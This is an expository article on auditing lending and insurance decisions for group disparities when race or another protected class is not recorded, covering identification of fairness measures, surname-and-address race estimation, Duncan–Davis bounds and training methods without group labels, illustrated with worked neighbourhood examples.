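# Measuring group disparities when the protected class is not recorded: which measures can be identified, and when

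## The disparity measures, the missing labels and the meaning of identification

Auto lenders in the United States may not discriminate against applicants by race, and with few exceptions they may not ask applicants their race either. Their loan files therefore record every approval and missed payment but not race, so compliance staff, state regulators and plaintiffs' experts cannot check directly whether a lender approves Black and white applicants at similar rates. Health insurers have a similar problem with their members.

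When the protected class is not recorded, auditors usually guess it. For race, an auditor can use census tables to work out probabilities from each applicant's surname and address, then compute a disparity from those probabilities. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) showed in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that, for the common measures of disparity, data of this kind generally fit many different values, and collecting more of the same data does not single one out. An auditor can still work out which values fit, and which further assumptions or records would narrow the range.

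### Why the records lack the group

In American lending, the labels are missing by design. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The rationale is that lenders will find it harder to act on these characteristics if they don't know them. A lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer.

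By contrast, when someone applies for a mortgage to buy or refinance a main home, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires the lender to ask for race, ethnicity, sex, marital status and age. The applicant may decline, and the lender then notes race, ethnicity and sex as best it can from appearance or surname. Researchers can therefore use mortgage records to test a method that guesses race, by hiding the race column and comparing the guesses with the recorded values. The CFPB will also require lenders to small businesses to collect similar data, with a compliance date of January 1, 2028. The ban still applies to car loans, credit cards and student loans.

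For health plans, Kallus and colleagues, in the 2020 revision of their paper, instead blame the cost of collecting the data and members' fear of discrimination if they answer. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, also say that plans could ask new members about race and ethnicity but could not get the same information for existing ones. In the European Union the obstacle is privacy law. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so a European auditor may well be able to compare men with women but not ethnic groups with one another.

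American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of group membership, from disparate impact, which means that a policy neutral on its face harms one group more than another without an adequate business justification. Statistics over thousands of decisions bear mainly on disparate impact, and the CFPB used to rely on such statistics. It inferred the race of car-loan borrowers from surname and address, and that analysis supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. The case was controversial, partly because studies on mortgage data, where race is recorded, found that the method tended to overstate disparities.

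Federal agencies have since stopped this kind of enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In a notice accompanying the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*, the CFPB announced that it had closed the parts of its open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, and had terminated orders based on it. The CFPB's *Supervision and Enforcement Priorities* rule out bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". They do not mention inferred race, but a disparity computed from surnames and addresses is statistical evidence, so it could hardly support a case alone. On April 22, 2026, the Bureau published a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's report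 to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Race is still no easier to observe, because the new rule kept the restrictions on asking about it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, points this out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. According to the same analysis, plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows them, and over car loans and credit cards under some state laws. Fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to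 Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

The rule is also under challenge. In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed a complaint arguing that it contradicts fifty years of settled interpretation (NFHA, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). At the end of 2026, a car lender still cannot ask about race in the ordinary course of business, and the people with a reason to estimate disparities are state officials, private plaintiffs and the lender's own staff.

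### The measures

Four variables describe each applicant. The decision Ŷ is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if the lender rejects it. The true outcome Y, which the lender tries to predict, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. The group A is a for the advantaged group and b for the disadvantaged one. The proxy Z is a recorded variable, such as surname or neighbourhood, that is statistically related to group. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the proportion of applicants in group a whose loans are approved, and the other expressions are read the same way.

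**Demographic disparity** asks how much more often the lender approves one group than the other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity holds when this difference is zero. The **selection-rate ratio** puts the same two rates into a fraction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

The ratio measure is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the advantaged group's. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which a ratio below four-fifths counted as evidence of adverse impact. The same difference in approval rates can correspond to very different ratios. Rates of 55% and 45% differ by 10 points, as do rates of 15% and 5%, but the ratio is 0.82 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

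Neither measure takes account of who would repay. The **equal opportunity gap** does, by comparing only creditworthy applicants:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

It asks whether people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Statisticians call each of the two terms a true positive rate. The **true negative rate gap** makes the corresponding comparison among people who would default, and asks whether the lender turns them away equally often:

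P(Ŷ = 0 | A = a, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 0 | A = b, Y = 0)

A positive value here means that the lender approves future defaulters from group b at a higher rate than those from the other group. **Equalized odds** requires the equal opportunity gap and the true negative rate gap both to be zero, so that the lender's error rates are the same for the two groups. An auditor has to determine both gaps to check it.

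The predictive value gaps reverse the conditioning. They start from the decision and look at the outcome. The **positive predictive value gap** asks whether approved applicants repay equally often in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | A = a, Ŷ = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = b, Ŷ = 1)

The **negative predictive value gap** asks whether rejected applicants would have defaulted equally often:

P(Y = 0 | A = a, Ŷ = 0) − P(Y = 0 | A = b, Ŷ = 0)

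Kallus and colleagues interpret these as differences in the "benefit of the doubt". If approved members of b repay more often than approved members of a, the lender may be applying a stricter standard to b. But a single cut-off applied to everyone can also produce unequal repayment rates when the groups have different distributions of risk.

The formula for a predictive value gap is the formula for an error-rate gap with Y and Ŷ swapped. An identification result for the equal opportunity gap therefore also applies to the positive predictive value gap after the same swap, as does a result for the true negative rate gap to the negative predictive value gap.

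A lender can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose 70% of group a and 50% of group b would repay, and a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. The lender makes no errors, so the error-rate gaps and the predictive value gaps are zero, but demographic disparity is 20 percentage points. Which measure should count is a legal and ethical question. An auditor without group labels also has to consider which measures the data can identify.

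### Two datasets and a small example

Kallus and colleagues treat the auditor's problem as one of combining two datasets. The **primary dataset**, such as a lender's own files, holds decisions, true outcomes and proxies (Ŷ, Y, Z). The **auxiliary dataset**, usually census tables, holds group and proxies (A, Z). For example, they pair the loan record of someone named Jones in ZIP code 94122, who was approved and later defaulted, with a table entry for the racial make-up of people named Jones in that ZIP code (47% white, 31% Asian or Pacific Islander, and so on).

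Only the proxy connects the two datasets. They share no identifier, such as a social security number, so the auditor cannot look up the race of a particular borrower who defaulted. The auditor knows how decisions and outcomes vary with the proxy, and how group membership varies with the proxy. But the disparity measures depend on how decisions and outcomes vary with group membership, and neither dataset contains that information. The setting also requires both datasets to describe the same population, which is a strong assumption when one covers loan applicants and the other covers residents.

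A small case from Chen and colleagues makes this concrete. Two neighbourhoods hold 100 loan applicants each. Group a predominates in the high-income neighbourhood and group b in the low-income one, and the lender favours group b slightly within each:

| | High-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group a | 70 | 30 |
| Applicants from group b | 30 | 70 |
| Approval rate, group a | 70% | 20% |
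| Approval rate, group b | 80% | 30% |
| Approval rate, everyone | 73% | 27% |

The lender approves 49 members of a in the high-income neighbourhood and 6 in the low-income one, or 55 out of 100. It approves 24 and 21 members of b, or 45 out of 100. The true demographic disparity is 10 points in favour of a, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.82. Within each neighbourhood, however, the disparity is 10 points in favour of b. The overall disparity favours a because most members of b live in the low-income neighbourhood, where the lender approves few people of either group.

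An auditor without group labels cannot see the rows that split approvals by group. The primary dataset shows approval rates of 73% and 27%, and the auxiliary dataset shows that group a makes up 70% of one neighbourhood and 30% of the other.

Chen and colleagues' example includes only approvals, but most of the measures also depend on who would repay, so the repayment figures below are invented. They agree with the approval rates above. Each neighbourhood has 100 applicants, so the figures are both counts and percentages.

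| | High-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 65 | 20 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 7 |
| Rejected, would repay | 15 | 30 |
| Rejected, would default | 12 | 43 |

We assume for now that the auditor knows these figures for everyone, although a real lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The auditor can calculate any of the rates for each neighbourhood from this table. In the high-income neighbourhood, 80 people would repay and the lender approves 65 of them, a true positive rate of 81%. In the low-income neighbourhood, it approves 20 of the 50 who would repay, or 40%. Among approved applicants, 89% would repay in the high-income neighbourhood (65 of 73) and 74% in the low-income one (20 of 27). Across both neighbourhoods, the lender approves 85 of the 130 people who would repay, or 65%.

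These figures all describe neighbourhoods or the whole population. Group a is concentrated in the neighbourhood with the higher true positive rate, but this does not establish that the equal opportunity gap favours a. The same reasoning applied to approvals would miss that the lender favours b within each neighbourhood. The example has a true demographic disparity against which to check a method, but no single true value for the equal opportunity or predictive value gaps, because these invented figures have no underlying split by group.

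### From surname and address to a probability of race

In the example the auxiliary dataset gives the group shares directly. Real auditors like to use surname as well as address, and then they face a practical obstacle. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of small areas and the racial make-up of common surnames, but no table of surnames by race within each area. **Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG)**, which health researchers developed in the late 2000s, puts the two tables together. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

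P(r | s, g) = P(g | r) × P(s | r) × P(r) / Σ P(g | r′) × P(s | r′) × P(r′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups r′. Each product is the share of the whole population that belongs to a group, lives in the area and bears the surname. Dividing by the sum turns the shares into probabilities that add up to one.

A population with the proportions of the lending example has two groups of equal size, with 70% of a and 30% of b in the high-income neighbourhood. In this illustration, 1 in 1,000 members of a and 4 in 1,000 members of b have the same invented surname. For someone with that surname in the high-income neighbourhood, the product is 0.70 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00035 for group a and 0.30 × 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.00060 for group b. The probability of belonging to b is therefore 0.00060 / 0.00095, or about 63%. It would be 30% based on the address alone and 80% based on the surname alone.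 For someone with the same surname in the low-income neighbourhood, the probability of belonging to b is about 90%.

Multiplying P(g | r) by P(s | r) is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group. As McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, once we know that someone is white, learning that their name is Smith must tell us nothing about where they live. They consider the assumption generally reasonable, but it is less plausible when a racial category combines people with different histories. The census, for example, counts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese descent as Asian, and an Asian person named Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States.

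Suppose that half of the members of b who bear the invented surname live in the high-income neighbourhood, compared with 30% of b as a whole. The correct probability that a bearer who lives there belongs to b is then 74%, but BISG still returns 63%.

BISG also needs census tables that accurately describe the population under study, and no tables do so perfectly. The census undercounts minority groups, the Census Bureau adds noise to protect privacy, and people move, are born and die after the count. Even so, McCartan and colleagues report that researchers generally find the probabilities accurate and well calibrated, meaning that among people BISG gives a 60% chance of being Black, about 60% are Black.

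That success is in predicting race, but an auditor wants to know about decisions. From a perfectly calibrated probability, an auditor can learn that 30% of the applicants with a certain proxy belong to group b, but not whether the lender approved them more or less often than the other applicants with that proxy. Most of the evaluations of BISG that Kallus and colleagues reviewed measured how well it classifies people, not its effect on the estimated disparity, which is usually impossible to check because race is missing.

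### Identification and sampling error

An auditor's estimate can be off for two unrelated reasons, and the usual margin of error reflects only one of them.

Sampling error arises because the auditor sees a limited number of cases. If 73 of 100 applicants in a neighbourhood obtain loans, the lender's long-run approval rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. With 10,000 applicants and the same approval rate, the margin shrinks from about 9 points either way to less than 1, and with a million it is under a tenth of a point. More data shrink the margin towards zero, but slowly, since making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many records.

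Now suppose that the auditor has records of a million applicants per neighbourhood and knows that the approval rate is 73%. The auditor still cannot determine the approval rate of group b, and more records of the same kind would not help, because they do not include group. The 73% is an average over the two groups, and it is consistent both with rates of 70% for a and 80% for b and with a rate of 73% for each. This is a failure of **identification**. A measure is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data allows only one value for it, so that someone with unlimited data of that kind could compute it exactly.

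Let P(A, Ŷ, Y, Z) be the joint distribution of group, decision, outcome and proxy. The auditor observes only two of its marginals, P(Ŷ, Y, Z) from the primary dataset and P(A, Z) from the auxiliary one. A measure is identifiable if it has the same value under every joint distribution with these marginals. To show that a measure is not identifiable, we only need two such distributions that give it different values.

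Identifiability therefore depends on what the auditor observes and what the auditor is willing to assume. The lender's overall approval rate is identifiable from the decisions alone, and the share of applicants from group b is identifiable from the two datasets together. If the files recorded every applicant's group next to the decision and the outcome, all the measures defined above would be identifiable. An assumption can also make a measure identifiable by excluding some of the full distributions that fit the data, provided the measure has the same value under all those that remain. But the auditor often cannot test such an assumption with the available data.

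When several values of the disparity are consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, the auditor can still report **sharp bounds**, the smallest range that contains all of those values. A method that returns a wider range leaves some information unused, while a narrower range requires extra assumptions. Sharp bounds can be informative even when they are wide. For example, if the whole range lies above zero, group a has the advantage whatever the missing labels are.

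The two kinds of uncertainty need to be reported differently. Sharp bounds give the range of disparities that would remain possible even with unlimited data. An auditor who estimates them from a finite sample must also allow for sampling error in each bound. The usual margin of error around a single estimate does not account for the missing labels. McCartan and colleagues show that when the errors in BISG probabilities are correlated with the outcome, the common method of weighting outcomes by those probabilities remains biased "even with infinite data". (Bias here means a systematic error in the estimate, not bias by the lender.) A study of a million car loans could therefore report a disparity with a margin of error of a tenth of a point and still be wrong by ten points.

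For simplicity, we ignore sampling error in the lending example and treat the percentages as exact, as if each neighbourhood's 100 applicants stood for an unlimited number with the same proportions. Any remaining uncertainty about the disparities then comes from a failure of identification.

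## What decisions and outcomes show without any group information

Suppose the auditor has only decisions and true outcomes, with no census tables, surnames or addresses. In the lending example, the two neighbourhoods then merge into one pool of 200 applicants:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 85 | 15 |
| Rejected | 45 | 55 |

The table contains no group information, so any way of dividing the 200 people between a and b fits the data. A measure is identifiable only if it has the same value under every such division.

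### Relabelling the applicants

Swapping the labels in any division, so that every member of a becomes a member of b and vice versa, leaves the table unchanged but reverses the sign of every difference between the groups. A demographic disparity of 10 points in favour of a becomes 10 points in favour of b, and a selection-rate ratio of 0.82 becomes 1.22. Data that fit a disparity in one direction therefore fit an equally large one in the other. They also fit no disparity, because random labels would give both groups the same rates.

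All five disparities can also be as large as 100 points in either direction. Demographic disparity is 100 points if all 100 approved applicants belong to a and all 100 rejected ones to b. The equal opportunity gap is 100 points if the 85 approved repayers belong to a and the 45 rejected repayers to b, because the lender then approves every repayer in a and none in b. The defaulters can belong to either group. The true negative rate gap reaches 100 points if the defaulters are split between the groups by decision, the positive predictive value gap if the approved applicants are split by outcome, and the negative predictive value gap if the rejected applicants are split by outcome.

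This construction fails for a measure only when the decision or outcome it compares is the same for everyone it covers. If the lender approves everyone, demographic disparity and both error-rate gaps are zero under any labels, but the positive predictive value gap is still undetermined because it equals the difference between the groups' repayment rates. For the lender with perfect foresight, only demographic disparity is undetermined, and it could take any value. Real lenders neither approve everyone nor predict perfectly, so an auditor cannot determine even the sign of any of these measures from their decisions and outcomes alone.

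### Adding the group's share of the population

Now suppose the auditor also knows what share of applicants belongs to b. Let p be that share, q the overall approval rate, and r_a and r_b the approval rates of the two groups. Then

q = (1 − p) × r_a + p × r_b

The lender's total approvals are the approvals in group a plus those in group b, and dividing by the number of applicants gives this weighted average. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) call it the accounting identity in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*. Ecological inference means learning about individuals from totals, such as estimating how Black and white residents voted from a district's vote count and racial make-up. The identity holds exactly in any sample, but it is one equation with two unknowns, the approval rates of a and b.

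It still limits the unknowns, because an approval rate must lie between 0 and 1. The approval rate of b is lowest when the lender approves members of a first and b gets only what is left over. It is highest when b comes first. This gives

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) ≤ r_b ≤ min(1, q / p)

These are the Duncan–Davis bounds, named after two sociologists who illustrated them with a numerical example in 1953. A formal theory followed only in 1995 and 2002, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The bounds need no assumption about how people behave, but they are generally wide, according to *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018).

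Substituting the identity into the definition of demographic disparity gives

r_a − r_b = (q − r_b) / (1 − p)

so the bounds on r_b translate directly into bounds on the disparity. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 300 of the 1,000 belong to b. If it approves all 300, the other 300 approvals go to the 700 members of a, whose approval rate is 43%. The disparity is then −57 points. If it approves no one from b, all 600 approvals go to a, whose rate is 86%, and the disparity is +86 points. Every value in between is possible too.

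In the running example, there are 100 approvals and 100 members of each group, so either group could have received all the approvals. The difference in approval rates could therefore be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, and knowing each group's share does not narrow that range.

Knowing the group shares never determines the sign of the disparity either. The earlier argument of swapping all the labels no longer works, because it would turn a 30% group into a 70% group, which the auditor now knows to be wrong. But random labels give a disparity of zero, and exchanging the labels of one approved member of b and one rejected member of a then moves the disparity in favour of a without changing the shares. The opposite exchange moves it in favour of b. Both exchanges are possible whenever the lender approves some people and rejects others.

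The size of the range depends heavily on the two inputs:

| Overall approval rate | Share of b | Possible approval rate of b | Possible disparity (a minus b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% | −100 to +100 |
| 60% | 30% | 0% to 100% | −57 to +86 |
| 95% | 30% | 83% to 100% | −7 to +17 |
| 95% | 5% | 0% to 100% | −5 to +100 |

When almost everyone gets a loan, the bounds can be useful. In the third row, b's approval rate is at least 83% of a's, so the lender meets the four-fifths rule of thumb whatever the labels are. But the bounds are weak for small groups. In the last row, the lender rejects 50 applicants in every 1,000, which could include every member of b.

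To narrow the range of the equal opportunity gap, the auditor would need the share of b among applicants who would repay, which the share among all applicants does not determine. In the running example, this gap and the other error-rate and predictive value gaps can still be anything from −100 to +100. If the auditor knew that half of the 130 repayers belonged to b, the same formula, with the true positive rate in place of the approval rate, would narrow the range of the equal opportunity gap to −69 to +69.

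### The worst-off group of a given size

The same arithmetic gives a guarantee that covers groups nobody has named. Count it as an error when the lender approves someone who would default or rejects someone who would repay, and let e be the overall error rate. A group cannot suffer more errors than the lender makes in total. So in any group with at least a share α of the applicants, the error rate is at most

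min(1, e / α)

This is the upper Duncan–Davis bound with errors in place of approvals. If the overall error rate is 5% and the group makes up at least 20% of applicants, then among 1,000 applicants there are 50 errors and at least 200 group members. The group's error rate is therefore at most 25%, which it reaches only if the group has exactly 200 members and all 50 errors fall on them. The same limit applies to any group that makes up at least 20% of applicants.

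The lender in the running example makes 60 errors in 200 decisions. A group containing half of the applicants can have an error rate of at most 60%, but for a group containing 20% of them the formula gives 100%, so it sets no limit.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)**, a term from finance, is the average loss in the worst α share of cases. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that if an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct decision as 0, CVaR equals min(1, e/α), where e is the overall error rate. Because the formula depends only on e, the model with the fewest errors overall already has the lowest possible CVaR, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect the worst-off by training a model to minimise CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) contains the same finding.

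This holds only for models that always give the same person the same answer. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models. Each misclassifies 10% of people, and no one is misclassified by more than one model. Choosing a model at random for each decision keeps the average error at 10%, but no one faces more than a 20% chance of an error, so CVaR for the worst 10% falls from 100% to 20%.

Graded losses, which penalise a prediction more the further it is from the truth, also avoid the problem, because two models with the same average loss can then differ in their largest losses. The average of the largest α share of losses is still an upper limit on the average loss of any group at least that large, as *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) also states.

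### Training without group labels

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this idea into a training method based on distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. DRO minimises the highest average loss over all reweightings within a set radius of the original data. They measure the radius by chi-square divergence and show that (1/α − 1)² is large enough to cover every group with a share of at least α. In practice, training leaves out people whose loss is below a threshold.

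They tested DRO on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Using paid testers' answers, they estimated that it would raise median satisfaction among minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and slightly lower satisfaction among majority users.

High losses in DRO may come from wrongly recorded outcomes rather than from a neglected group. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, therefore train a second model to find regions of the data where the first makes many errors, and give those regions more weight when training the first. They compared this method, ARL, with DRO and ordinary training on three standard datasets. They hid race and sex during training, then used them to find the group for which each model performed worst. The table below gives AUC, the probability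 that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The DRO scores come from the better of two ways of tuning it.

| Lowest AUC of any group | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school admission (LSAC) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL helped a little on two datasets but not on the third, COMPAS, while DRO did much worse than ordinary training on two of the three. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the outcome data in COMPAS are noisy. They also found that a simple model could predict race from the other columns with at least 90% accuracy in the first two datasets, but only 61% in COMPAS. ARL therefore seems to work when the recorded data contain a good proxy for group, which an auditor without group labels cannot assume.

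More recent work gives little reason to expect such training to close gaps between groups reliably. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), reports that better worst-case performance also improves measures such as equalized odds in some experiments but not in others. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, class ARL among the methods that can reduce accuracy. *Grad2Fair* (2026), a method for network data, also looks for hints of group membership in a model's mistakes. Its preliminary study used synthetic data with known groups, so it does not show whether a model's mistakes on a real lender's files contain the same hints.

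Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared other methods on American census survey data. When he hid all group labels from the models, these methods became equivalent to ordinary training. When he reran ordinary training with a different random seed, which also changed the sample, the race-and-sex group with the lowest accuracy changed about 58% of the time. Two models can therefore have the same worst-group accuracy even if the group with the lowest accuracy is different in each.

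### Why a worst-case limit is not a disparity

If the overall error rate is 5% and group b makes up 20% of people, group b could have a 25% error rate while group a has none, or group b could have no errors while group a has a rate slightly above 6%. Both cases respect the 25% limit, but a different group is worse off in each. DRO and ARL cannot show which case holds, because they change the model without revealing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-off group cannot be measured directly without labels. They also call their method unsuitable for loans, since the people it protects may not be the members of a group known to suffer discrimination.

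Improving the worst result is also a different goal from equalising results. If a new model cuts group a's error rate from 20% to 10% and group b's from 30% to 25%, the worst-off group gains but the gap grows from 10 points to 15. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, also use CVaR, but aim for similar losses across groups. They first average the losses within each group, which requires group labels.

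Even equal error rates would leave the disparity measures open, because the overall error rate combines wrongful approvals with wrongful rejections. Here is one way to divide the 200 applicants in the running example:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 60 | 25 |
| Approved, would default | 15 | 0 |
| Rejected, would repay | 15 | 30 |
| Rejected, would default | 10 | 45 |

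The lender makes 30 errors in each group of 100, so both error rates are 30%. Yet it approves 75% of group a and 25% of group b, a demographic disparity of 50 points. Among people who would repay, it approves 80% of group a and 45% of group b, an equal opportunity gap of about 35 points. Swapping the group labels reverses both gaps and leaves the error rates unchanged.

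## Why a proxy-labelled dataset usually leaves the measures undetermined

Census tables rule out many of the ways to divide applicants into groups that would fit the decisions and outcomes alone. In the running example, group a cannot have received all 100 approvals, because 73 of them went to the high-income neighbourhood, where only 70 applicants belong to a. Many other divisions still fit the data, and Kallus and colleagues proved that this is usually the case. The exceptions require proxies that predict perfectly. In the most realistic exception, an automated model makes the decisions and all its inputs appear in the auxiliary data. This makes demographic disparity identifiable, but not the equal opportunity gap.

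### One free number in each neighbourhood

Sort the 100 applicants from the high-income neighbourhood by group and decision, and let x be the number of approved applicants who belong to a:

| High-income | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 73 − x | 73 |
| Rejected | 70 − x | x − 43 | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The row totals come from the primary dataset and the column totals from the auxiliary one. Neither dataset contains the four numbers inside the table. If the auditor knew x, they could fill in the other three cells by subtraction, but they know only the totals and that no cell can be negative, so x can be anything from 43 to 70. In the low-income neighbourhood's table, the number of approved members of a can be anything from 0 to 27.

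Mathematicians call each way of filling in such a table a **coupling** of its two sets of totals. Suppose there are 100 loan files, 73 marked "approved" and 27 "rejected", and 100 labels, 70 marked "a" and 30 "b". A coupling assigns one label to each file. The auditor knows how many there are of each kind of file and label, but not which label belongs on which file. A complete population consists of one coupling for each proxy value, and the coupling in one neighbourhood doesn't restrict the coupling in another. If a lender has applicants in 1,000 mixed neighbourhoods, the auditor therefore has 1,000 undetermined numbers.

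Adding surnames to addresses splits each neighbourhood's table into smaller ones, one per surname, and each still has its own free number. The split helps only if the smaller tables have more lopsided totals, for instance because nearly everyone with a certain surname in a certain area belongs to one group.

Adding the true outcome leaves more numbers undetermined. Each file now carries one of four stamps (approved or rejected, combined with would repay or would default), so the table for each neighbourhood has eight cells. The auditor knows four row totals and two column totals, but one of these six follows from the others. Five independent totals for eight cells leave three free numbers per neighbourhood. With three racial groups instead of two, there would be six.

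### Three populations behind the same records

In the actual population of the example, the lender approves 49 members of a in the high-income neighbourhood and 6 in the low-income one. Suppose another population is identical except that one approved member of b and one rejected member of a in the high-income neighbourhood have exchanged group labels. Each person keeps the same address, decision and repayment behaviour, so the primary dataset is the same. The neighbourhood still has 70 members of a and 30 of b, so the auxiliary dataset is also the same. But a has one more approval and b has one fewer. Since each group has 100 members, the demographic disparity is 2 percentage points higher.

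Fourteen exchanges of this kind raise the disparity from 10 points to 38. Five exchanges in the opposite direction bring it down to zero:

| | Actual population | After 14 exchanges towards a | After 5 exchanges towards b |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income, approved from a | 49 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| High-income, approved from b | 24 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Low-income, approved from a | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
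| Low-income, approved from b | 21 of 70 | 21 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| Demographic disparity | 10 points | 38 points | 0 points |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.82 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Demographic disparity is not identifiable in the example. All three populations produce the same two datasets, but one satisfies demographic parity, one narrowly passes the four-fifths rule of thumb, and one fails that rule badly.

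### The general condition for demographic disparity

Proposition 2 of Kallus and colleagues extends this to any lender and any proxy. Its first part concerns demographic disparity. Suppose that, for some set of proxy values that covers more than a zero share of applicants,

0 < P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) < 1 and 0 < P(A = a | Z = z) < 1

Demographic disparity is not identifiable if there is even one neighbourhood where both groups live and the lender approves some applicants and rejects others. In that case, at least two joint distributions of group, decision, outcome and proxy agree with both datasets but have different demographic disparities.

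The proof generalises the exchange of labels. Demographic disparity can be written as

[1 / P(A = a) + 1 / P(A = b)] × P(A = a, Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1) / P(A = b)

The auditor knows everything in this expression except P(A = a, Ŷ = 1), the share of all applicants who both belong to group a and get a loan. In the running example that share is 55 out of 200, or 0.275, and the formula gives 4 × 0.275 − 1 = 0.10. The disparity increases linearly with this share, so two populations with different values of it have different disparities.

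To construct the first of two such populations, Kallus and colleagues have the lender approve both groups at the same rate within each proxy value. This population always agrees with the data, whether or not it resembles the real one. Auditors who treat it as the real one are assuming conditional independence. In any neighbourhood with members of both groups and both approved and rejected applicants, this population contains approved and rejected members of each group. Exchanging the group labels of a small share of approved members of b and rejected members of a within that neighbourhood gives the second population.

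The same argument applies to the selection-rate ratio. If an exchange raises a's approval rate, it lowers b's, so the ratio of b's rate to a's must fall.

One mixed neighbourhood is enough to meet the condition, so the proposition alone does not show how serious the problem is. If the only mixed neighbourhood held ten of a lender's million applicants, the disparity would still not be identifiable in the strict sense, but its possible values would hardly differ. In real lending data, though, nearly every neighbourhood is mixed. Kallus and colleagues conclude that any single estimate computed from proxies is "fundamentally spurious". That is harsh, since such an estimate may happen to be close to the truth, but its precision does come from an assumption rather than from the data.

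### Why the equal opportunity gap is harder

To compute group a's approval rate, an auditor divides a's approvals by the number of applicants from a. Census tables supply the number of applicants, so only the number of approvals is missing. To compute a's true positive rate, the auditor must divide by the number of people in a who would repay, which neither dataset contains. In the running example, anywhere from 50 to 100 of the 130 repayers could belong to a.

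Even knowing every group's approval rate in every neighbourhood would not help an auditor much. The next table shows two ways of labelling the applicants, with each pair of numbers giving the number of people from a, then the number from b. Both labellings fit the two datasets and have the actual approval rates from the example, 70% and 80% in the high-income neighbourhood and 20% and 30% in the low-income one.

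| | Total | Labelling that favours a | Labelling that favours b |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income: approved, would repay | 65 | 49 and 16 | 41 and 24 |
| High-income: approved, would default | 8 | 0 and 8 | 8 and 0 |
| High-income: rejected, would repay | 15 | 9 and 6 | 15 and 0 |
| High-income: rejected, would default | 12 | 12 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Low-income: approved, would repay | 20 | 6 and 14 | 0 and 20 |
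| Low-income: approved, would default | 7 | 0 and 7 | 6 and 1 |
| Low-income: rejected, would repay | 30 | 0 and 30 | 24 and 6 |
| Low-income: rejected, would default | 43 | 24 and 19 | 0 and 43 |

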